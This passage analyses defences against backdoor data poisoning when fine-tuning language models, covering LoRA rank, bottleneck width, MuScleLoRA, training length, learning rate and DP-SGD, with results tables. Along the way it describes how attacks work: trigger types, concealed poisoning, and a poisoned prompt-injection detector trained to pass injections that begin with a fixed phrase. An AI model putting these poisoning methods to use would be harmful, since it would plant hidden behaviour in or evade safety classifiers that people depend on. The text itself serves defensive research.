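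The narrow network does not have unusually few trainable parameters either. LoRA had about 300,000 in Hu and colleagues' RoBERTa-base experiment. If the PEFT method defines 300,000 parameters, Proj2 has 300,000 weights at a width of 1 and 76.8 million at a width of 256. The narrowest network therefore trains slightly more parameters than plain LoRA, and the widest trains more than half as many as full fine-tuning.

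What the width does change is how fast V moves. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to V, and η the learning rate. If the program trained V directly, plain gradient descent would change it by −ηg at each step. In the network, let h now stand for the whole list of values that enters Proj2. Gradient descent changes Proj2's weights by −ηghᵀ, and multiplying this by h gives the effect on V:

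change in V from updating Proj2 = −η‖h‖²g

This is the ordinary step with the learning rate multiplied by ‖h‖², the sum of the squares of the values in h. If those values are about the same size at every width, the sum is 256 times larger at a width of 256 than at 1. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly η per step, so V moves by about η times the sum of the absolute values in h, which also grows in proportion to the width. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 would then have much the same effect as dividing the learning rate by eight.

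The updates to Proj1 and E complicate the comparison. They change h, which shifts V along the columns of Proj2's weight matrix. At a width of 1 there is only one column, so early in training V may move much faster in that direction than in any other, which favors some solutions over others. But the column's direction changes as Proj2 trains, so V isn't confined to it. The strength of this preference depends on the starting values and the optimizer.

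Some of the published results are hard to explain if a width of 1 left only one adjustable direction. At that width, RoBERTa still reached about 92% accuracy on SST-2. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items, a width-1 network reached 92.20% on the reviews and also sorted the news by topic with 71.21% accuracy. One direction can hardly be enough for both tasks if BERT needs 1,861 random directions for MRPC. A task can need far fewer directions when they are learned rather than random, and *Different Tunes Played with Equal Skill* uses just four for a single task, but the training that finds them must be free to choose them. The width-1 network could also learn at least part of a backdoor, since its syntactic ASR rose to 65.90% when the team added more poison.

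The feature maps also fit the explanation based on speed, because the model with width 1 ended training in a state that the model with width 256 had passed through early on. Still, a narrow bottleneck and a low learning rate gave different results. On the sentence trigger, full fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate had a higher ASR than the narrowest bottleneck (60.75% against 42.21%) and slightly lower accuracy. On the style trigger, the low learning rate did better, with an ASR of 42.21% against 60.86%. These runs also differ in which parameters they train, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of width.

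A cleaner test would be to train the width-1 network at a much higher learning rate. If its ASR rose to the level of the wide network, narrowing would be working only by slowing down learning. Either way, a victim who narrows the bottleneck and then raises the learning rate to recover some accuracy might bring the backdoor back.

### Scaled inputs and trusted samples

Wu and colleagues adopted the idea of reducing capacity but considered it too weak alone, especially against syntactic and style triggers and in large models, which have spare capacity. Their method, MuScleLoRA (multi-scale low-rank adaptation), trains LoRA modules in every attention layer. It also scales some of the values inside LoRA to speed up learning of the task, and uses a few dozen trusted samples to guide the updates.

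The scaling follows from their finding that the task requires more abrupt changes in the model's output than the trigger does. In the LoRA module at the model's penultimate layer, the method multiplies each of the values between the two thin matrices by a fixed factor:

output = Wx + B(S ⊙ Ax)

W, A and B are the same matrices as in ordinary LoRA, and x is the input. S is the list of factors, and ⊙ multiplies each value in Ax by one factor. For BERT-base, the factors are 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, so this module has a rank of 8. For Llama2, they are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

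Suppose two reviews need opposite labels but differ by only 0.1 in one of the values in Ax. The output then has to change over a very short distance. Multiplying that value by 20 puts the reviews 2 apart, so a much smoother function can separate them. Since networks tend to learn smooth functions first, the model should learn the distinction sooner.

The factors don't change which corrections LoRA can learn, because different weights in B could produce the same corrections without them. For example, a weight of 0.2 in B with a factor of 20 has the same effect as a weight of 4 without the factor. Like the width of Zhu and colleagues' bottleneck, the factors affect how fast the model learns, but they are meant to speed up learning of the task instead of slowing down all learning.

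The trusted samples serve to correct the gradient. For each batch from the suspect dataset, the program computes the usual gradient g. It also computes a gradient g_c from a batch of clean samples, which the victim might have labeled by hand. It then builds an aligned gradient that points in the direction of g_c:

g_a = (|g · g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

The fraction sets the length of g_a according to how far g extends along the direction of g_c. The absolute value keeps the update pointing along the clean gradient even when the two gradients conflict, so the suspect batch affects only the update's length. Without it, a batch whose gradient opposed the clean one would push the model away from the correct answers on the clean samples.

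Following so few samples exclusively can leave the model undertrained, so the method mixes some of the original gradient back in:

ĝ = (1 − μ)g_a + μg

For BERT and RoBERTa, Wu and colleagues used 96 clean samples and raised μ steadily from 0 to 0.1 during training. For GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama2 (7 billion parameters), they used 128 clean samples and kept μ at 0.

### How much the clean samples contribute

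Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and removed parts of the method to see what each one contributes. These are their results for BERT-base, averaged over word, sentence, syntactic and style triggers, in percent:

| Training | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: ASR | AG News: accuracy | AG News: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.3 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| LoRA only | 88.9 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
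| Gradient alignment only | 90.8 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| LoRA and scaling | 87.4 | 52.4 | 89.5 | 68.0 |
| LoRA and gradient alignment | 82.1 | 32.4 | 85.0 | 4.4 |
| All three | 87.2 | 22.6 | 87.4 | 6.5 |

On SST-2, LoRA lowers the average ASR by 23 points, scaling lowers it by another 16, and the clean samples lower it by another 30. On AG News, the same steps lower it by 15, 2 and 62 points. LoRA and scaling, which need no trusted data, therefore account for somewhat more than half of the reduction on SST-2 but only about a fifth on AG News. About three quarters of their reduction on AG News comes from the word trigger, whose ASR fell from 51.25% to 2.63%, and most of the rest comes from the style trigger. The sentence trigger's ASR on AG News stayed at 100% with LoRA and was 99.94% with LoRA and scaling.

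This division depends on the order of the steps, because the clean samples help very little without LoRA. Gradient alignment alone lowered the average ASR by 4.5 points on SST-2 and did not lower it on AG News. One possible reason is that each update keeps a small share of the original gradient. The length of g_a equals the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and g_c. At μ = 0.1, the original gradient therefore outweighs the aligned one whenever the cosine is below about 0.11, as it may well be in a model with over 100 million trainable weights. Full fine-tuning could then learn the trigger from the remaining share of g, whereas LoRA learns from it more slowly.

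Scaling mainly protects accuracy once the clean samples are in use. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 5 points on SST-2 and 2 points on AG News. On AG News, removing it also lowered the ASR slightly. But on SST-2, scaling improved both accuracy and ASR, so it does more there than offset the damage from gradient alignment.

The clean samples do not have to come from the same source as the suspect data. When Wu and colleagues replaced the SST-2 samples with longer film reviews from IMDB, BERT-base's ASR rose by at most about 2 points for any trigger. BERT-large was more sensitive to the change. Its ASR rose from 17.54% to 30.15% for the syntactic trigger and from 21.16% to 33.88% for the style trigger, but fell for the sentence trigger.

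### MuScleLoRA compared with simpler restraints

Wu and colleagues report an average ASR below 15% across several datasets. For BERT-base, the average over 16 combinations of four datasets and four triggers is 10.8%, lowered by very low rates on AG News and on Lingspam, a collection of emails. They tested the two largest models only on SST-2, where the averages are higher, at 20.0% for GPT2-XL and 22.6% for Llama2. These figures don't necessarily mean that a backdoor survived, since clean models also have higher ASRs on SST-2.

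The team's baselines for limited capacity were ordinary LoRA, adapters and prefix-tuning, with a bottleneck of 8 in BERT and RoBERTa and 2 in the larger models. They did not include the network that generates all the parameters together, so their comparison does not directly test Zhu and colleagues' method. Both teams did test RoBERTa-base on SST-2, however. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the accuracy, in percent:

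| Trigger | LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | MuScleLoRA (Wu and colleagues) | Bottleneck of 1 (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 26.54 / 92.09 | 13.26 / 88.08 | 11.62 / 92.48 |
| Sentence | 63.05 / 91.87 | 21.16 / 88.91 | 42.21 / 92.81 |
| Syntactic | 38.60 / 90.99 | 20.28 / 89.07 | 42.11 / 91.98 |
| Style | 67.33 / 91.54 | 20.61 / 88.41 | 60.86 / 91.43 |

The two groups used different learning rates and may have used different trigger sentences and paraphrases, so small gaps between their results mean little. Against the word trigger, the bottleneck was about as effective as MuScleLoRA, its accuracy was more than 4 points higher, and it needed no clean samples. MuScleLoRA was far better against the other three triggers. A victim therefore has a strong reason to label a hundred samples by hand for MuScleLoRA if they expect paraphrases, but little reason if they expect only inserted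 words.

Some of the baseline results should be interpreted cautiously because the model failed to learn the task. With LoRA and the sentence trigger, Llama2's ASR was 93.53%, but its accuracy was only 59.39%. A model that labels nearly every review "positive" would produce similar numbers without having learned any trigger. Adapters reduced BERT's ASR on Lingspam to below 10% for all four triggers, but accuracy fell from over 98% to between 83% and 87%, which the team attributes to underfitting. Llama2's result for the word trigger is more informative because LoRA cut the ASR from 98.13% to 16.56% with an accuracy of 96.21%, slightly above that of the undefended model. LoRA had much less effect on the syntactic trigger (78.07% ASR) and hardly any on the style trigger (93.86%).

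MuScleLoRA's results on GPT2-XL and Llama2 are weak evidence that limited capacity prevents backdoor learning. With μ at 0, every update points along the clean samples' gradient, and the suspect dataset determines only the update's length. An optimizer such as Adam would even out much of the differences in length. In effect, these models learned sentiment from 128 trusted reviews and had almost no opportunity to learn a trigger, whatever their capacity. Llama2's remaining 39.03% ASR with the style trigger probably comes mostly from errors that a clean model would also make on such paraphrases.

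Llama2 still reached accuracies of 94% to 95%, within 2 points of the undefended model, so the defense is useful to a victim who has the clean samples. But Wu and colleagues don't compare it against a model trained on the 128 clean samples alone, so it is unclear what the victim gains from using the suspect dataset.

### Lower ranks in recent models

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude from theory and experiments that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which has no trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) adds regularization to LoRA to defend against weight poisoning.

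Two studies from May 2026 varied the rank while training on poisoned data. *Poison with Style* (2026) attacks models that write code, so that prompts in a certain coding style make them produce code with security holes. For one model, the attack succeeded more often at each higher rank from 4 to 32. The paper attributes this to higher ranks being closer to full fine-tuning.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recognize prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a language model's instructions. The training data had 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labeled "benign". In this scenario, the attacker also trains and publishes the LoRA modules, but Lelle used an ordinary training procedure.

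| Rank | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8 | 96.3 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| 32 | 100.0 | 95.4 |

The three training runs at rank 8 had attack success rates between 51.7% and 55.0%, whereas clean models at that rank had a rate of 1.7%. Lowering the rank weakened the backdoor without reducing accuracy, as the theory of moderate fitting predicts.

This is also better evidence than the bottleneck experiments that the number of directions itself matters, because LoRA's rank actually restricts which corrections the model can learn. Lelle used the same learning rate, number of steps and α at every rank. LoRA's scaling factor α/r was therefore twice as large at rank 8 as at rank 16, so it can't explain why the backdoor was weaker at rank 8.

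Halving the rank lowered the average ASR only about as much as removing six or seven of the 25 poisoned samples. When Lelle kept the rank at 16 and used fewer poisoned samples, the average ASR was 45.6% with 18 samples and 56.1% with 19.

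## Fewer epochs, lower learning rates and bounded gradients

If a narrow bottleneck protects a model mainly by slowing its training, a victim could get similar protection without an extra network by training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues tested both with full fine-tuning. They expected a high learning rate for a few epochs to have roughly the same effect as a low one for many.

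### Learning rate times steps

This rough equivalence follows from the way Adam works. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. The result rarely goes far beyond 1 or −1, so in one step a weight moves by at most about the learning rate, however large the error is. Over a whole run, this gives an approximate limit:

movement of a weight ≤ learning rate × number of steps

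At 217 steps per epoch on SST-2, ten epochs at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ let each weight move by up to 2,170 × 0.00002 = 0.043. That is about twice the typical size of RoBERTa's weights when its pretraining began, which was 0.02. One epoch at the same rate lets each weight move by up to 0.0043, and ten epochs at 10⁻⁶ by up to 0.0022.

Most weights stay well inside the limit because their gradients change sign from batch to batch. If the signs were random, the steps would largely cancel out, and the typical distance a weight moves would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose a victim divides the learning rate by ten and trains for ten times as many steps. The limit stays the same, but the random part of the movement shrinks to about a third. A larger share of the movement then comes from patterns that push the weights the same way in batch after batch, which include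 both the task and a consistent trigger.

Learning-rate schedules also upset the equivalence. Many training programs lower the rate steadily to zero, which halves the total movement allowed. That total then depends on how the victim shortens the run. At a starting rate of 2×10⁻⁵, a run planned for one epoch allows 0.0022, while stopping a ten-epoch run after its first epoch allows 0.0041, because the rate has hardly begun to fall. Many programs also start with a warm-up, during which the rate climbs from zero. If the warm-up fills the first epoch of a ten-epoch run, stopping there allows only about 0.0022.

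Updates from rare signals can briefly exceed the limit. With Adam's default settings, a weight whose gradient has been zero for a long time can move by about three times the learning rate when a nonzero gradient arrives. This applies to the embedding of a trigger word that occurs in only a few dozen samples.

The product is useful only for comparing runs that train the same weights. PEFT methods such as LoRA usually need much higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so a product of 0.01 with LoRA is not comparable to 0.01 with full fine-tuning.

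### Epoch and learning-rate sweeps on RoBERTa

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base's weights for 10, 2 or 1 epochs, at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for word triggers and 5×10⁻⁶ for syntactic ones. In a second sweep, they trained for 10 epochs at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁶, 1×10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁷. On SST-2, AG News and HSOL, using fewer epochs or lower learning rates sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in most cases and had little effect on accuracy.

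The team also ran both sweeps on SST-2 with sentence and style triggers, and those results provide a check on the equivalence. The table sorts them by learning rate times number of steps, assuming a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate. A different batch size would change all the products by about the same factor.

| Trigger | Epochs | Learning rate | Rate × steps | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
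|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 10 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.043 | 94.78 | 100.00 |
| Sentence | 15 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.016 | 94.62 | 100.00 |
| Sentence | 10 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.011 | 94.89 | 99.89 |
| Sentence | 10 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | 93.03 | 94.08 |
| Sentence | 2 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | 93.03 | 86.95 |
| Sentence | 10 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.0011 | 91.60 | 60.75 |
| Sentence | 1 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.0011 | 90.77 | 35.20 |
| Style | 15 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.065 | 94.29 | 87.28 |
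| Style | 10 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.043 | 94.23 | 86.18 |
| Style | 10 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.011 | 94.45 | 77.85 |
| Style | 2 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.0087 | 94.01 | 72.15 |
| Style | 1 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.0043 | 93.79 | 61.84 |
| Style | 10 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | 93.30 | 61.18 |
| Style | 10 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.0011 | 91.76 | 42.21 |

For the style trigger, ASR falls every time the product of epochs and learning rate falls, whether through fewer epochs or a lower rate. This is good support for treating the two settings as one. Reducing the rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷ cut the style trigger's ASR from 86.18% to 42.21% and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points.

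With the sentence trigger, cutting training from 15 epochs to one lowered the ASR from 100% to 35.20% and accuracy from 94.62% to 90.77%. Most of the drop in ASR came from removing the second epoch, since the ASR was still 86.95% after two epochs. The remaining 35.20% is more than double a clean BERT's 15.4%, so some of the backdoor probably survived.

The sentence results also include two pairs of runs in which the number of epochs times the learning rate is the same. In both pairs, the run with more epochs and a lower rate had the higher ASR, 60.75% against 35.20% in the first and 94.08% against 86.95% in the second. This is expected from the argument about random movement, because the longer run makes more progress on any consistent pattern. In the first pair, the longer run also reached slightly higher accuracy. The smaller ASR gap in the second pair could be due to chance. If the difference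 is real, cutting epochs protects somewhat better than cutting the learning rate by the same factor.

To compare its methods with ONION and other defenses against the sentence trigger, the team used the width-1 bottleneck rather than single-epoch training. The attack success rate was 7 points lower with single-epoch training, but accuracy was 2 points higher with the bottleneck.

The team's mixture of film reviews and news items shows how the same restraints affect a rare but harmless pattern. With full fine-tuning, going from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy on the reviews only slightly, from 94.95% to 93.68%, but lowered accuracy on the news topics from 92.79% to 83.92%. The model learned much of the rare task even under the strongest restraint, the lowest learning rate, where it sorted 69.13% of the news items correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A trigger should take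 longer to show up in the results because, unlike a news topic, it has to outweigh the review's sentiment.

### The failure on AG News

Neither restraint did much against the syntactic trigger on AG News. Clean models have a low ASR on that dataset, so distorted paraphrases can't explain the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the syntactic rewriting changes news items so much that RoBERTa learns the trigger easily, leaving little or no time between learning the task and learning the trigger.

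The size of the dataset may have contributed. AG News has 120,000 training samples in its standard form, so an epoch with batches of 32 takes 3,750 steps, 17 times as many as on SST-2. If the team used the full set, each weight could move by up to 0.019 in one epoch at 5×10⁻⁶ or in ten epochs at 5×10⁻⁷. Even in these most restrained runs on AG News, the weights could then have moved further than in ten epochs at 5×10⁻⁶ on SST-2, where the sentence trigger worked almost every time. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the syntactic trigger is the only exception the team names, and the runs with word triggers used the same number of samples. Still, a victim who reuses "one epoch" on a larger dataset may be applying a much weaker restraint.

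### An earlier case of early stopping

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed stopping training early as a defense two years before Zhu and colleagues' study. Its triggers were phrases that ordinary users might write, such as "James Bond: No Time to Die". The attacker adds negative sentences about the film to the training data and labels them positive, so that the model later classifies any review mentioning the film as positive.

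The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on a larger version of the same film-review data, with 67,439 examples that include labeled sentence fragments. The attack needed only 50 poisoned examples, or 0.07% of the data. To test it, the team replaced the main noun phrase in 100 negative sentences with the trigger, and the model labeled all 100 positive. Accuracy on held-out validation data was 94.7%, compared with 94.8% without poisoning.

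During training, validation accuracy rose quickly and then largely leveled off, while the attack's success rate climbed gradually. Wallace and colleagues concluded that stopping sooner than usual is a moderate defense that reduces accuracy somewhat. Ordinary early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy peaks, does not help, because the attack reached its 100% success rate on models trained that way. The team also pointed out that a victim unaware of the attack has no good criterion for choosing an earlier point.

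The attack's slow rise fits the two-stage account, but it would also be expected with so little poison. Each epoch has 50 poisoned samples spread over about 2,100 steps, so most batches contain none. The average batch in Zhu and colleagues' experiments contained about three.

Wallace and colleagues also built a concealed attack, whose poisoned samples never mention the trigger phrase. A search algorithm replaces the phrase with words that have a similar effect on training, which produces odd sentences such as "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time". With 50 of these samples, the attack succeeded 49% of the time for the trigger phrase "James Bond". The team tested early stopping only against the attack whose samples contain the phrase. Early stopping might work less well against the concealed samples, because the search uses several models stopped at different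 epochs, which favors poison that works at more than one stage of training.

Research on images confirms that it matters how quickly a network learns the poison. *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective* studied poison that covers an entire dataset and is meant to make it useless for training. The sooner a network reached a low loss on the poison, the lower its best test accuracy was at any point in 100 epochs, so a victim could gain less by stopping at the right moment.

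### Bounding what one sample can teach

Fewer epochs and lower rates restrain the whole dataset equally. Another approach restrains each sample separately, so that no single one can move the weights very far. The usual tool is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which researchers developed to stop models from revealing their training data. In each step, the program computes a separate gradient g_i for every sample in the batch. It shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, adds the gradients together, and then adds random noise:

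clipped g_i = g_i × min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

update = −(learning rate / batch size) × (Σ clipped g_i + noise)

The noise comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is C times a number called the noise multiplier. Before the noise is added, one sample can move the weights by at most the learning rate times C, divided by the batch size.

Clipping could delay a backdoor because poisoned samples tend to have long gradients once the model has learned the task. Suppose a batch has 29 clean samples with gradients of length 0.5 and three poisoned samples with gradients of length 5, and the gradients within each group point the same way. Without clipping, the clean samples contribute 14.5 and the poisoned ones 15. Clipping each gradient to a length of at most C = 1 reduces the poisoned contribution to 3 and leaves the clean one at 14.5. But the clean gradients keep shrinking as the model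 fits those samples better. Once their length falls to 0.05, they contribute only 1.45, less than the poisoned samples, so clipping in this example prolongs the moderate-fitting stage but doesn't make it permanent.

Many fine-tuning programs already clip gradients, but they clip the average over the batch. This scales down the contributions of clean and poisoned samples by the same factor, so the poisoned samples' share of the gradient stays the same. With Adam, which rescales the gradient, this clipping may hardly slow training. A victim who wants to limit the influence of individual samples has to clip each sample's gradient before averaging, which takes more computation.

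In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed this approach as a general defense against poisoning. They found that gradients from poisoned samples are usually larger than clean ones and point in a different direction. They call any training method that reduces both differences "gradient shaping". In one experiment, they stamped a white square on 1% of the images in a clothing dataset and labeled those images "coat". The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones in the early epochs, but the difference shrank as the network learned the new feature.

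However, the team did not test DP-SGD against that backdoor. Its main tests used attacks without a trigger, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test input. The models were small and did not process language. In the test closest to fine-tuning, the team took a simple classifier of shopping records, already trained on clean data, and continued training it on poisoned data. With a clipping limit of 4 and very little noise, the success rate of attacks with a single poisoned sample fell from 46.58% to 17.81%. In another run, against one target and with the same limit but more noise, the attack failed. The poisoned gradient in that run was on average 1.14 times as long as the clean ones, compared with 7.46 times in ordinary training.

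When Hong and colleagues let the attacker add several poisoned samples, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping limit they tried. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of samples the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipping limits how much each sample can change the model, but the attacker can compensate by adding more samples that push it the same way. The result with several samples matters most here because a backdoor always uses many such samples. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7.14%, but it also removed about three quarters of the model's accuracy.

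### The privacy guarantee and its limits

Differential privacy puts a number on how much one training record can matter. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S)

DP-SGD satisfies a slightly looser version that adds a tiny allowance to the right side. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. At ε = 1, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000. For k records, the factor is e^(kε), so the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds poisoned records.

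Ma, Zhu and Hsu, in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that differentially private training resists an attacker who can poison only a few items, and that the protection weakens as the attacker poisons more. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that differential privacy is not a defense in itself. Early evidence from text classifiers was more encouraging. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, reported that private training weakened or even eliminated backdoor attacks with a small loss of accuracy.

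### Private training of larger language models

Direct tests on large language models are scarce. The clearest one comes from Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, a software library for studying how defenses against one risk affect others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with rank-8 LoRA on the larger version of SST-2. The trigger was "cf", inserted at a random position, and the attacker changed the labels. The team trained each model five times and averaged the results:

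| Poisoned samples | Share of data | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, ε = 8 (%) | Accuracy, ε = 8 (%) | ASR, ε = 1 (%) | Accuracy, ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4 | 2.4 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 90.3 |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9 | 3.6 | 94.2 | 2.0 | 90.1 |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95 | 54.7 | 94.1 | 50.2 | 89.5 |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100.0 | 97.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 88.1 |

A model trained on clean data without a defense reached 95.8% accuracy. Private training at ε = 8 kept accuracy within 2 points of that level and removed a nearly perfect backdoor planted with 67 poisoned samples. The defense worked about half the time against 673 poisoned samples and was practically useless against 3,367. The stricter setting lowered accuracy by another 4 to 6 points and gave little additional protection.

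Waheed and colleagues give two explanations for the pattern. The first is that the guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more records. To reduce the cost of an attack by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (1/ε) ln τ records. This bound fits the direction of the results but can't account for the protection at 67 samples. If the cost is the attack's failure rate, going from 98% failure to 2% is a factor of 49, and at ε = 1 the bound rules this out only for attackers with fewer than four records. At ε = 8, a single record could be enough. The second explanation, which is more convincing, is that a few dozen poisoned samples are outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, whereas thousands form a group whose gradients reinforce one another.

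The very low ASRs at ε = 1 may also be partly due to the model predicting the attacker's target label too rarely. With 67 poisoned samples, the model misclassified about 10% of ordinary reviews but only 2% of triggered ones. Inserting "cf" hardly changes a review for a model without a backdoor, so most of the errors on ordinary reviews were probably on those with the target label.

Most of the experiments with limited fitting poisoned 10% of the data, twice the share at which DP-SGD failed here. Against word triggers at that ratio, Zhu and colleagues' narrowest bottleneck still held RoBERTa's ASR to 11.62%. The models and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that limiting each sample's influence does nothing about a pattern that hundreds of samples share, while limiting the total movement of the weights restrains shared patterns too. Waheed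 and colleagues did not test this directly with a run that used fewer steps or a lower learning rate. They did test ONION, which deletes odd words and was the better defense against a trigger as conspicuous as "cf". It kept the ASR between 6.8% and 8.3% at every amount of poison and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Other recent tests of DP-SGD concern different threats, but they show that the performance lost depends on how much the model has to learn. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies malicious code that makes a model memorize secrets in the victim's data. DP-SGD with ε = 4 stopped the attack completely but removed more than half of the gains from fine-tuning on tasks that required new abilities. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) used DP-SGD on Llama-3.1-8B to prevent the theft of fine-tuning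 data, with mathematics problems as the task. The defense worked, but the paper describes it as far from practical because of the lost performance and extra computation. Sentiment is easier to learn because a pretrained model can already recognize much of it.

Noise can also interfere with defenses that look for poison. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. A malicious participant who skipped the clipping and noise achieved an ASR of almost 100% with no other defense in place. One who applied them was much less successful, but the paper warns that the noise may hide the statistical signs that detectors use to recognize poisoned updates.

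## Standard LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Most people choose LoRA to save memory and computing time, not for security. Liang and colleagues describe it as the default for industrial fine-tuning and cite Apple's on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, which uses rank-16 LoRA modules. If LoRA alone stopped models from learning triggers, many victims would already have some protection without knowing it.

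Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, whereas Zhu and colleagues find that unmodified LoRA and adapters do not defend well. Both can be right, because a model trained with LoRA can learn a trigger less thoroughly than a fully fine-tuned one but still well enough for the attack to work. If LoRA's advantage comes from its low rank, it holds at any learning rate, but if it comes from slow learning, a victim who trains LoRA harder loses it.

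### Robustness as a change in the updates

Liang and colleagues compare two training runs, one on a clean dataset and one on a poisoned version of it. They measure how much the poison changes the weight updates:

M = average of ‖ΔΘ − ΔΘ̃‖∞

Here, ΔΘ is the updates in the clean run and ΔΘ̃ is those in the poisoned run. The ∞-norm gives the largest difference in any single weight, and the average is over datasets and training steps. A small M means that the poison hardly affected training, but not that the model learned its task, since M would also be zero if training never changed the weights.

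M is hard to compare between LoRA and full fine-tuning because it depends on the whole course of training, and the team considers the largest single difference a poor metric anyway. It therefore turns to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar the gradients of two inputs are:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

In this formula, f is one of the model's outputs, such as its score for "positive", and ∇f lists how that score would change with each trainable weight. The kernel is useful because it predicts how a training step on one input affects the output for another. After one small step of gradient descent on x′, with learning rate η and loss L,

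change in f(x) ≈ −η × K(x, x′) × ∂L/∂f(x′)

Suppose the model trains on a hostile review that contains "cf" and has the label "positive". The training step raises the score of that review and of every other review whose kernel with it is greater than zero. Other reviews that contain "cf" share part of their gradient with it, so their scores rise more than those of similar reviews without the trigger. The backdoor forms as these increases add up over many poisoned samples.

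### The kernel of a LoRA layer

In full fine-tuning, a single layer with n inputs computes Wx. Raising the weight in row i and column j changes output i in proportion to x_j, so the gradient of each output with respect to its row of weights is x. The layer's kernel for two input vectors x and x′ is therefore x · x′.

With LoRA, the layer computes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is frozen and B starts at zero. Changing A has no effect at first, because B multiplies the result by zero. Changing an entry of B alters an output in proportion to one entry of Ax, so the kernel is Ax · Ax′, which equals xᵀAᵀAx′. Subtracting one kernel from the other gives the relation that Liang and colleagues use:

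K_LoRA = K_full + xᵀ(AᵀA − I)x′

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The comparison now depends only on AᵀA − I, and in particular on its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors in certain directions. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 0, LoRA learns as fast as full fine-tuning. With an eigenvalue of −2/3, LoRA learns a third as fast, and with −1 it can't learn from that direction.

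### Checking the eigenvalues

A theorem by Liang and colleagues gives conditions under which LoRA's kernel is never larger than that of full fine-tuning. LoRA's matrix A has r rows and n columns, and its entries start as random numbers with variance σ². If σ² is below 1/n and r is at most n, the theorem describes AᵀA − I as negative semi-definite, meaning it has no positive eigenvalues. But the theorem also lists the eigenvalues of AᵀA − I as r values of σ²n, which is positive, and n − r values of 0.

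These two statements contradict each other, because σ²n is positive. Taken literally, the listed values would make LoRA's kernel larger than that of full fine-tuning and reverse the paper's conclusion. They are approximately the eigenvalues of AᵀA before the subtraction. Subtracting I lowers each of them by 1, so the correct list is:

- r eigenvalues near σ²n − 1
- n − r eigenvalues of exactly −1

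The standard LoRA software uses a variance of 1/(3n), which puts the first group near −2/3. BERT-large, the model in the team's main experiments, has layers of width 1,024. At rank 8, each LoRA module of that width therefore starts with eight directions in which it learns at about a third of the normal speed and 1,016 in which it can't learn.

The first group is only near −2/3 because the random rows of A differ slightly in length and aren't exactly perpendicular. For large matrices, the nonzero eigenvalues of AᵀA lie roughly between σ²n(1 − √(r/n))² and σ²n(1 + √(r/n))². For BERT-large at rank 8, this puts the first group between −0.72 and −0.61.

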